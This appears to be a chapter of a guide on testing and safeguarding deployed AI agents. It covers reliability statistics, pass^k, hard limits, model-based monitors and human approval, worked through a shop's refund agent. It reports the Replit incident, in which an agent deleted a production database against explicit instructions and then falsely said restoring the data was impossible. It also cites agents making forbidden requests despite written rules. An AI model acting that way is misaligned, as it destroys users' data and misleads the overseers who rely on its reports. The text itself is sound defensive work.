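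A shadow copy of the shop's agent can read the live database, but it must send its refunds to a simulated tool. If it had a working `issue_refund`, both versions would pay Dana. The comparison is also valid for only one reply at a time, because Dana sees only the old version's replies. If the old version asks for her postcode and the shadow version asks for a photo of the kettle, she will answer the question about the postcode, and the test won't show how she would have responded to the request for a photo.

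In a gradual rollout, the conversation can continue because the customer is talking to the new version. If the shop gives the new version 10% of its traffic for a week, it will handle about 233 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 has a 90% chance of appearing at least once and will harm about two customers, compared with 23 if everyone had the new version. This works only if monitoring or a complaint reveals the fault and the team can quickly switch back. Comparing this week with last week is also a poor way to measure small differences, since the customers and their requests may have changed too.

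An A/B test avoids that problem because both versions run at the same time on randomly chosen customers. To detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%, with the same power as before, the shop needs about 1,400 conversations with each version, or just over eight days of traffic. If the new version is that much worse, about 42 extra conversations will fail during the test, compared with 300 in a month of full release. Detecting a fall of 1 point takes about ten weeks. The shop should assign versions by customer rather than by conversation. Otherwise a returning customer could get both, and one version might read notes that the other had stored.

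The result also depends on what the team measures, as the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o showed. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues point out that a support agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult or frustrated customers to people, which lowers the share of cases it resolves itself. The shop should therefore track both figures, as well as outcomes that take longer to appear, such as whether the customer has to write again within a week.

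## Why a passing suite does not protect a single run

Suppose a new version of the shop's agent passes every offline test and then does well in an A/B test. The next day, Dana writes in about her cracked kettle. To infer from the tests that her conversation will probably go well, the shop has to rely on four premises:

- The agent that answers Dana has the same configuration as the one in the tests.
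- Her conversation resembles the test tasks.
- The scorers were right to pass the trials that they passed.
- The trials were independent, so 300 passes amount to 300 pieces of evidence.

Any of these can be false. Even when all four are true, they support only a conclusion about how often conversations like Dana's fail.

### How each premise can fail

Pan and colleagues warn that test evidence may no longer be valid once the prompt, policy, model, tools or workflow changes. A repair is also a change, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. A team that releases a new version every week never runs one long enough to do this. Some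 confidence may carry over from the previous version if the change is small, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini found no method for predicting one site's results from another's. The problem is worse for agents. Rabanser and colleagues explain that classical reliability calculations assume a known distribution of demands, but an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list.

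It is easy to overlook that a run may be longer than the suite's tests. If each step of a conversation succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, a five-step conversation succeeds 90% of the time and a fifteen-step one 74%. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models long office tasks in real business software. The best models passed about 44% of the checkpoints, yet no model fully completed more than 3.8% of the tasks. The errors weren't independent. In one task, an agent registered a client as a person instead of a company, which lost it 1 point out of 33 and also caused it to fail four later checks worth 9 points.

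**Correct scorer.** If a scorer passes a fifth of all bad runs at random, the true failure rate is 1.25 times the measured one, and a team can correct for this. A scorer that can't detect a certain kind of failure is a more serious problem, because no number of trials will reveal how common that failure is. The kettle task's scorer, for example, can't detect replies that wrongly deny a refund. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the harness and the scorer now matter more than the number of trials.

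If the 300 passes come from ten trials on each of 30 tasks, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent passes, because results on the same task can be correlated. Production failures can also cluster. An average of 100 failures a month might mean about three a day, or all 100 in one afternoon when the payment service is slow.

### The rule of three

Now suppose that all four premises hold. If the agent fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

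$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials with no failures. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1%, which still allows 100 failures a day for an agent that handles 10,000 runs a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one fails | Failures still possible in 10,000 runs |
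|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1 |

An agent's failure rate has to be far below the bound for it to pass such a test reliably. An agent that fails once in 200 runs on average has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Even at one failure in 1,000 runs, the chance is 74%.

Running 30,000 trials of a short support conversation would cost $6,000 at $0.20 per trial. A complex agent might cost $5 to $15 per run, which would bring the total to between $150,000 and $450,000. The team would have to pay again for each new configuration.

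Aviation engineers met this problem on a larger scale decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even one failure in a billion hours means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

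The number of runs matters for a support agent as it does for an aircraft, even though the agent doesn't need to be as reliable. If each conversation with the shop's agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, a month with 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate the chance that a clean record will continue. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of $m$ more clean runs after $n$ clean ones is roughly

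$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

After 300 clean trials, Dana's conversation has a 99.7% chance of success. The chance that every conversation succeeds is 50% over the next 300 and 3% over the next 10,000, so the shop has almost no reason to expect a month without failures.

Someone who already has good reason to trust the agent can draw a stronger conclusion, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short test adds little to that trust. Researchers have since developed more cautious versions of this calculation, called *conservative* Bayesian methods, which find the least favourable result across all starting beliefs that fit what the assessor is willing to state. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies this approach to tests that may not be independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako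 and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure.

Fixing each failure as it appears improves reliability, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

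### Repeated success and pass^k

The average pass rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all $k$ trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but pass^k is more relevant to a shop issuing refunds, because it can't try several refunds and keep the best.

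To estimate pass^k, the team runs each task $n$ times, counts the $c$ successes, and calculates

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \binom{c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks. For each task, the fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials in which every trial passed. If a task passes eight of ten trials, then 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only passes, which gives 22%. Simply raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%. That shortcut is too high on average, because it treats the observed pass rate as if it were exact.

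The measure can distinguish between two agents with the same average pass rate. For example, Agent A passes each task 80% of the time, while Agent B always passes half of the tasks and passes each of the others 60% of the time.

| | One trial | pass^2 | pass^5 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| Agent B | 80% | 68% | 54% | 50% |

Agent B is easier to manage than Agent A. Once the shop knows which half of the requests Agent B handles unreliably, it can send those to a person and let the agent handle the rest. The shop can't do this with Agent A, because neither half is safe to leave to it.

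Pass^k measures success across repetitions of the same task. With either agent, a single random customer has an 80% chance of success, and five customers with five tasks chosen at random have a 33% chance of all succeeding. A high pass^k helps decide where to deploy an agent, but it is still an average over tasks.

Real agents usually fall between these patterns. In the original 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The model must therefore have been highly reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

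### Guarantees for one customer

Dana might want a guarantee that covers a customer with her order, her history and her way of writing. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem, using the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range, such as 10 to 15 mmHg, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure.

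*Marginal coverage* of 95% means that the ranges are right for 95% of patients on average. *Conditional coverage* of 95% means that the range has a 95% chance of being right for each patient, whatever their age, symptoms or family history. A method can achieve marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if it is right often enough for older patients.

Standard methods achieve marginal coverage if new patients come from the same population as earlier ones, but useful conditional coverage is impossible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, for almost any patient whose exact profile is new, the range would have to be infinitely wide on average. This is because the earlier data cannot rule out that people with the new profile respond differently.

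They then tried a weaker requirement, under which the ranges must be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a certain share of patients. Their theorem concerns predicted ranges, but the arithmetic behind it applies equally to an agent's failures. If the agent fails at an overall rate $r$, and a group accounts for a share $\delta$ of conversations, then

$$\text{failure rate in the group} \le \frac{r}{\delta}.$$

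If 1% of all conversations fail, a group that makes up half of them can have a failure rate of at most 2%. The limit is 10% for a group that makes up a tenth, and in a group that makes up a hundredth, every conversation could fail. To be sure that no group of at least a tenth of conversations fails more than 5% of the time, the shop would need an overall failure rate of 0.5% or less. Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method of predicting ranges does essentially better than requiring a lower overall error rate in this way.

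The team can learn more if it names the groups in advance, as it does with slices. By the rule of three, 60 clean trials in a slice put the upper bound on its failure rate at 5%. Ten slices would take 600 clean trials, or just over 1,000 if the shop wants 95% confidence in all ten bounds together. But each slice's failure rate is also an average. Dana belongs to the slice for damaged goods, and also to many smaller groups, such as customers who write from a phone about an order that someone else paid for.

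*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) surveys later methods, which get closer to individual guarantees by relaxing the guarantee or adding assumptions. For an agent, the natural assumption is that it behaves similarly on similar requests.

### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested that assumption in a broader study of reliability. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 165 tasks in the GAIA benchmark, which involve web research and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed an earlier audit.

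Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the format of the tools and their data. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

Each task's outcome consistency score is $(2s-1)^2$, where $s$ is the share of its five runs that succeeded, and the overall figure is the average across all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the figure is useful only alongside the pass rate. It also slightly overstates consistency, because with five runs per task an agent that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.2 rather than 0.

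Consistency was low for all 15 models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. The newest models weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order.

Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. On GAIA, rewording markedly reduced several models' performance. On τ-bench, it reduced performance only slightly for most of the leading models, possibly because an airline task allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls. Assuming that an agent will treat similar requests similarly is therefore safer for refunds than for open-ended research, where a slightly different reading of the question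 can lead the agent to take different steps.

### Whether an agent's confidence identifies its failures

An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if it could flag its own failures. Whether it can depends on the calibration and discrimination of its confidence ratings. *Calibration* is how closely the ratings match the actual success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds in 90% of the runs it rates at 90% confidence. *Discrimination* is the ability to give successful runs higher ratings than failed ones. An agent that succeeds in 90% of conversations and reports 90% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its operator can't use the ratings to decide which conversations to check.

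Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations fail, and staff have time to review the 1,000 with the lowest ratings. If the ratings are unrelated to whether a conversation failed, the staff will find about 20 of the failures, the same as if they chose conversations at random. If the ratings discriminate well between failures and successes, the staff might find most of the 200.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had not improved noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On τ-bench it had generally improved, but from a very low level. For most models, keeping only the runs with the highest confidence gave no higher success rate than keeping runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Nearly all the models were also badly overconfident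 on τ-bench, whose tasks most resemble the shop's.

Across all their measures, Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. That conclusion depends partly on how they defined and weighted the measures. They used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and 26 airline tasks with five runs each give just 130 results per model. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest, so its figures may not apply to current agents. A team can repeat the confidence test on its own agent by adding only one question at the end of each trial.

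### When a single failure is severe

A pass rate counts every failure equally, but one failed run can do far more damage than a hundred ordinary failures. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit when the agent deleted his production database, which held live data. According to Tom's Hardware, it did so during a freeze on changes and against explicit instructions.

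The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025), he reports that the restore function worked after all. The damage was therefore smaller than it first appeared, but a user who had believed the agent might have given up on the data.

Public accounts don't describe how Replit had tested the agent, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests missed this risk or never covered it. NDTV (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promising a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Rabanser and colleagues include Replit among the companies whose agents had seemed capable in internal assessments, but give no details of those assessments. They also argue that Replit could have exposed the weakness before release by testing harm severity and whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deletion when it was reworded. This is plausible,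 but they didn't test Replit's agent. Even if the agent had obeyed the ban in 300 out of 300 trials, that result would have been consistent with it ignoring the ban once in every 100 runs on average.

The shop could also lose more money with a version of its agent that fails less often. Suppose version A fails in 2% of conversations, and each failure costs $5 of staff time. Over 10,000 conversations, that comes to $1,000. Version B fails in only 1%, but one in ten of its failures is a refund of $4,200 instead of $42. Those ten overpayments cost almost $42,000. A suite of 300 trials would probably rank version B higher, and there is a 74% chance that version B would make no overpayments in those trials.

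Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their separate harm measure weights violations of low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A high-severity violation therefore counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, which is far too little for a deleted database. The shop would do better to estimate the cost of each kind of failure in dollars and list separately the failures it can't accept, however rare.

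Testing alone can't show that such a failure will never happen. After the incident, Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its restore function, and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). If an agent has no access to the production database, the shop doesn't need to know how often the agent would try to delete it. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend designing the surroundings of critical software so that safety doesn't depend on the software being extremely reliable. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems.

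### Whether a better average lowers Dana's risk

A lower failure rate does make a typical run safer. If a new version cuts the rate from 4% to 1% and Dana is a random customer, her risk falls by three quarters. Over 10,000 conversations, 300 fewer will fail, which is a good reason to run the suite and release the new version.

But a better average doesn't lower the risk for every customer. Suppose the failure rate falls from 4% to 0.5% for 99% of customers, but rises from 4% to 50% for the 1% who paid partly with a gift card. The overall rate still falls to about 1%. The new version is the better choice for Dana if the shop doesn't know how she paid, but a much worse one if it knows she used a gift card. The most useful estimate of her risk therefore comes from the narrowest group that includes her and has enough data.

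### Whether deterministic inference would solve the problem

Another objection is that randomness causes these failures, so they would disappear if the model always gave the same output for the same input. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't achieve this, but suppose another method did.

A deterministic agent would still fail unpredictably in use. Butler and Finelli explain why with ordinary software, which is already deterministic. A program handles each input either correctly or incorrectly every time, but inputs arrive in an order nobody can predict, so its failures look random. If an agent that succeeds in 98% of conversations were made deterministic, it would always succeed on 98% of inputs and always fail on the other 2%. Dana still wouldn't know which group her message belonged to. It might work with the word "cracked" and fail with "broken", and the shop's suite would contain at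 most a few of the ways to describe a damaged kettle.

Deterministic inference would make testing easier. If the tools and the simulated customer were deterministic too, one trial per task would be enough, and any changed result would come from the team's own edit. Engineers could also reproduce every reported failure exactly. But repeating a failed request word for word would never help, whereas today a second attempt sometimes succeeds. Pass^5 would rise to equal the ordinary pass rate, because each task would either always pass or always fail. An agent that passes 80% of tasks would then have a pass^5 of 80%, but one customer in five would still have a failed conversation.

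## Checks that act while the agent is running

Nobody can predict how Dana's conversation will go, but software between the agent and its tools can still change the outcome. Suppose the agent looks up her order for a $42 kettle, verifies her identity, then requests `issue_refund` for 4,200 because it wrote the amount in cents and the tool expects dollars. The shop can still stop the $4,200 refund until the payment service receives the request.

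A *hard limit* is ordinary code that refuses certain requests, such as any refund above the price of the order, whatever the model writes. A *model-based check* uses a language model to judge whether a request looks acceptable, so it sometimes passes harmful requests and stops good ones. Logs and alerts report a faulty refund only after the money has gone, so they can't stop it, though they may help the shop prevent the next one.

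### One faulty refund, check by check

| Check | The shop's rule | Effect on the $4,200 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can issue refunds but can't edit prices or accounts | None, because refunds are part of its job |
| Argument validation | A refund can't exceed what the customer paid for the order | Blocks it |
| Spending limit | At most $500 per refund and $2,000 per day | Blocks it |
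| Step limit | At most 15 tool calls per conversation | None, because this is the third call |
| Dry run | The tool first shows what the refund would do | Stops it if code or a person compares the preview with the order |
| Confirmation | A member of staff approves refunds above $200 | Stops it if that person notices the amount |
| Delayed payment | Refunds wait an hour before the money moves | Staff can cancel it if they notice in time |
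| Handover | A person takes over after three blocked requests | None, unless other checks block it first |

A dry run depends on separating the right to propose an action from the right to carry it out. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for agents that run computer networks. If only the shop's agent reads the preview, it may repeat its mistake about cents.

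Approval also has to apply to one exact request. Otherwise the agent could get approval to send $42 and then send $4,200. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ties each confirmation to the exact arguments and the current state of the records, and lets the agent use it only once.

The shop can't always rely on reversing a refund. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, staff can cancel eligible card refunds in Stripe's dashboard for only 30 minutes. Software is more restricted, as Stripe's *Cancel a refund* limits cancellation through the programming interface to refunds that are waiting for the customer to act. If the shop wants time to undo refunds, it therefore needs to hold them in its own queue, which makes every customer wait longer.

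A slightly different fault would pass all of these checks. Suppose Dana bought two kettles in separate orders, for $42 and $58, and reports that the cheaper one is cracked, but the agent refunds the $58 order. Dana is verified, the order is hers, the amount matches the price, and the refund is too small to need approval. Only her message identifies the cracked kettle, so a rule that checks the database can't detect the mistake. A model that reads the conversation might, and so might Dana if the shop asks her to confirm the item. If the agent instead wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify for a refund, it makes no payment request, so a check on tool calls can't prevent the error.

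### What a hard limit depends on

Agents can break rules written in their prompts. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents a written rules file and put a gate, a filter with no model in it, in front of a test service. Agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three without the file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests. In 45 runs without the gate, such requests reached the service seven times. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file helped, but the gate didn't depend on agents following the rules.

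Hard limits work best when they are enforced outside the agent's code. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a gateway that checks every tool call passing through it, so changing the agent's prompt or model can't turn the check off. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), an AWS announcement carried by HKU SPACE, describes rules that depend on what happened earlier in the session. One rule requires a value in a call to match what an earlier call returned, which would catch a refund amount that differs from the price returned by `look_up_order`. Another blocks the next purchase once the session's budget has run out.

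A limit can still fail. The agent may have another tool, such as `issue_store_credit`, that bypasses it. The database may hold the wrong price. Two refunds running at once may each fit within the remaining budget but together exceed it, unless the code reserves the money before sending either. The rule itself may be wrong. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

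In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how much such rules can vary in quality. They added four gates to an airline agent whose tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that broke the written policy. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat of the experiment. In a separate audit, they compared each blocked request with the correct solution. The cancellation gate was right to block all 161 of its requests, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases. In a retail test, where the tools already enforced the rules, gates brought no measurable gain.

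Blocking a bad request doesn't complete the task. In one airline task, the gate tested by Sankar and colleagues repeatedly blocked the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five trials. Refusing calls without an explanation lowered success on customer-service tasks from 72.7% to 68.9%. When the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly below the original rate. Agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. The gate's design ensures this as long as the records are accurate and every call passes through it.

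The shop should therefore return the reason for a refusal and limit repeated attempts. OpenAI stops its coding agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. When the shop's agent reaches its limit, the shop should send a person the conversation, the blocked request, the rule it broke and a statement of whether any money has moved. The refund should stay unpaid until someone answers.

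### When a model does the checking

Some checks can't be written as code, such as whether the order the agent chose matches Dana's complaint. Suppose a model checks 10,000 runs, 50 of which contain a harmful action, and that it catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones.

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good runs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
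| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alarms, about 18%, are real. In general, if a share $h$ of runs is harmful, and the check catches a share $c$ of those and wrongly stops a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{hc}{hc+(1-h)f}.$$

Because harmful runs are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of stopped runs that are harmful far more than catching more harm does. Catching all 50 harmful runs would raise that share only to 20%, while cutting wrongful stops from 2% to 0.5% of harmless runs would raise it to 47%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a monitor that fired on 29.3% of harmless runs in a benchmark. That rate would produce about 2,900 false alarms here.

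Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the rates of false alarms and misses for a deployed check. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reconsiders only the flagged actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The set had only 52 dangerous actions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

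If 50 in 10,000 actions were harmful, about half of the full system's alarms would be real, compared with 5% for the first stage alone. The full system's false-alarm rate is per action, so a run with ten checked actions has up to a 4% chance of at least one false alarm.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as enough. The shop's check could likewise treat "please just sort this out" as permission for any refund.

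A rule is also not a hard limit if a model decides when it applies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a system in which a model sorted tools into categories such as spending or deleting, and code enforced the user's rule for each category. The code worked as intended, but the model sorted some tools incorrectly, so a rule that banned a category failed to block 14% of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

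### The people who must approve

Human approval also has an error rate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the model-based check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

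The content of an approval prompt also affects people's decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, and 24.2% when the prompt also showed the user's original restriction, the earlier steps and their combined effect. However, the fuller prompt also reduced approvals of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8% and increased the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

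If the shop's staff review all 244 alarms and approve harmful requests as often as the volunteers did with the ordinary prompt, they will let through about 25 of the 45 harmful actions that the model caught. The model missed another five, so about 30 of the 50 harmful actions will go ahead, or about 16 with the fuller prompt. The staff might do worse than the volunteers, since most of their alarms would be false, whereas half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe.

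Letting people set rules in advance may not reduce the burden much. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Participants who could write standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. Those who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Some of these were harmless, such as a call to confirm a flight, but the figure is still 32% without that call.

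People may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and automatic approval had contributed to the damage in 80 of them.

Approval requests work better when they are rare and show the person what matters. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. A model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven, and only three cases went to a person. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. In a separate test, the reviewing model caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which agents went beyond their instructions.

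It makes sense to ask for approval before irreversible actions, because they are usually rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified only 0.8% of about a million tool calls as irreversible. Refunds are harder to undo than most actions, so the shop also needs a dollar threshold for them. For refunds above $200, the approval prompt could show the order price and the refund side by side in large type.

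### Testing the checks before release

The shop can't test its limits properly by waiting for the agent to make mistakes, because a good agent may make no forbidden request in 200 tasks. The harness should send forbidden requests to the checks directly:

- A refund of exactly $42, which should pass, and one of $42.01, which shouldn't.
- A refund before the identity check, and one for another customer's order.
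- Two refunds sent at the same moment that together exceed the daily limit.
- An approved request whose amount changes after approval.
- A valid request while the order database is unavailable.

The last test shows whether the limit *fails closed*, meaning it blocks the payment when it can't complete its check. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, allowing the call if they crash. That may suit some uses but would be a poor choice for refunds. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) includes a test that swaps an approved item for a changed version to see whether the old approval still works.

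*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) directly tested a confirmation step. On a fixed set of 16 requests, the software carried out every approved action and blocked every declined one. The paper notes that this doesn't show whether people understood what they approved. An earlier version of the confirmation prompt had shown only the tool's name.

Testing the code that enforces a hard limit supports a stronger claim than testing the model. If the agent requests no excessive refund in 300 trials, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to one in 100 runs. The code takes only a few inputs, such as the refund amount and the order price, and always gives the same result for the same inputs. The shop can test all 100,001 amounts from $0 to $1,000, in one-cent steps, against a $42 order in seconds. If the code passes and every payment goes through it, no refund in that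 range can exceed the price of that order, however often the model requests one. Sankar and colleagues go further and prove that their checking code matches its formal specification, but the proof doesn't show that the specification matches the company's policy.

A daily limit also caps losses when the failure rate is unknown. If every conversation went wrong, a working $2,000 limit would still keep the day's refunds to $2,000. But it would delay legitimate refunds on a busy day, so the suite needs tasks that come close to each limit.

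A model-based check needs the same validation as an LLM judge, using labelled examples of harmful and good requests.

The shop should also run the whole suite with its checks switched on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that recordings made without a check may not predict the results once a block changes what the agent does next. After a block, the agent might correct the amount, give up or promise Dana money it can't send.

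The scorers should count attempted and completed violations separately. If a new prompt makes the agent request excessive refunds ten times as often and the limit blocks them all, the final databases might look the same as before even though the agent has got worse. Faults that the limit doesn't cover may also have become more common.
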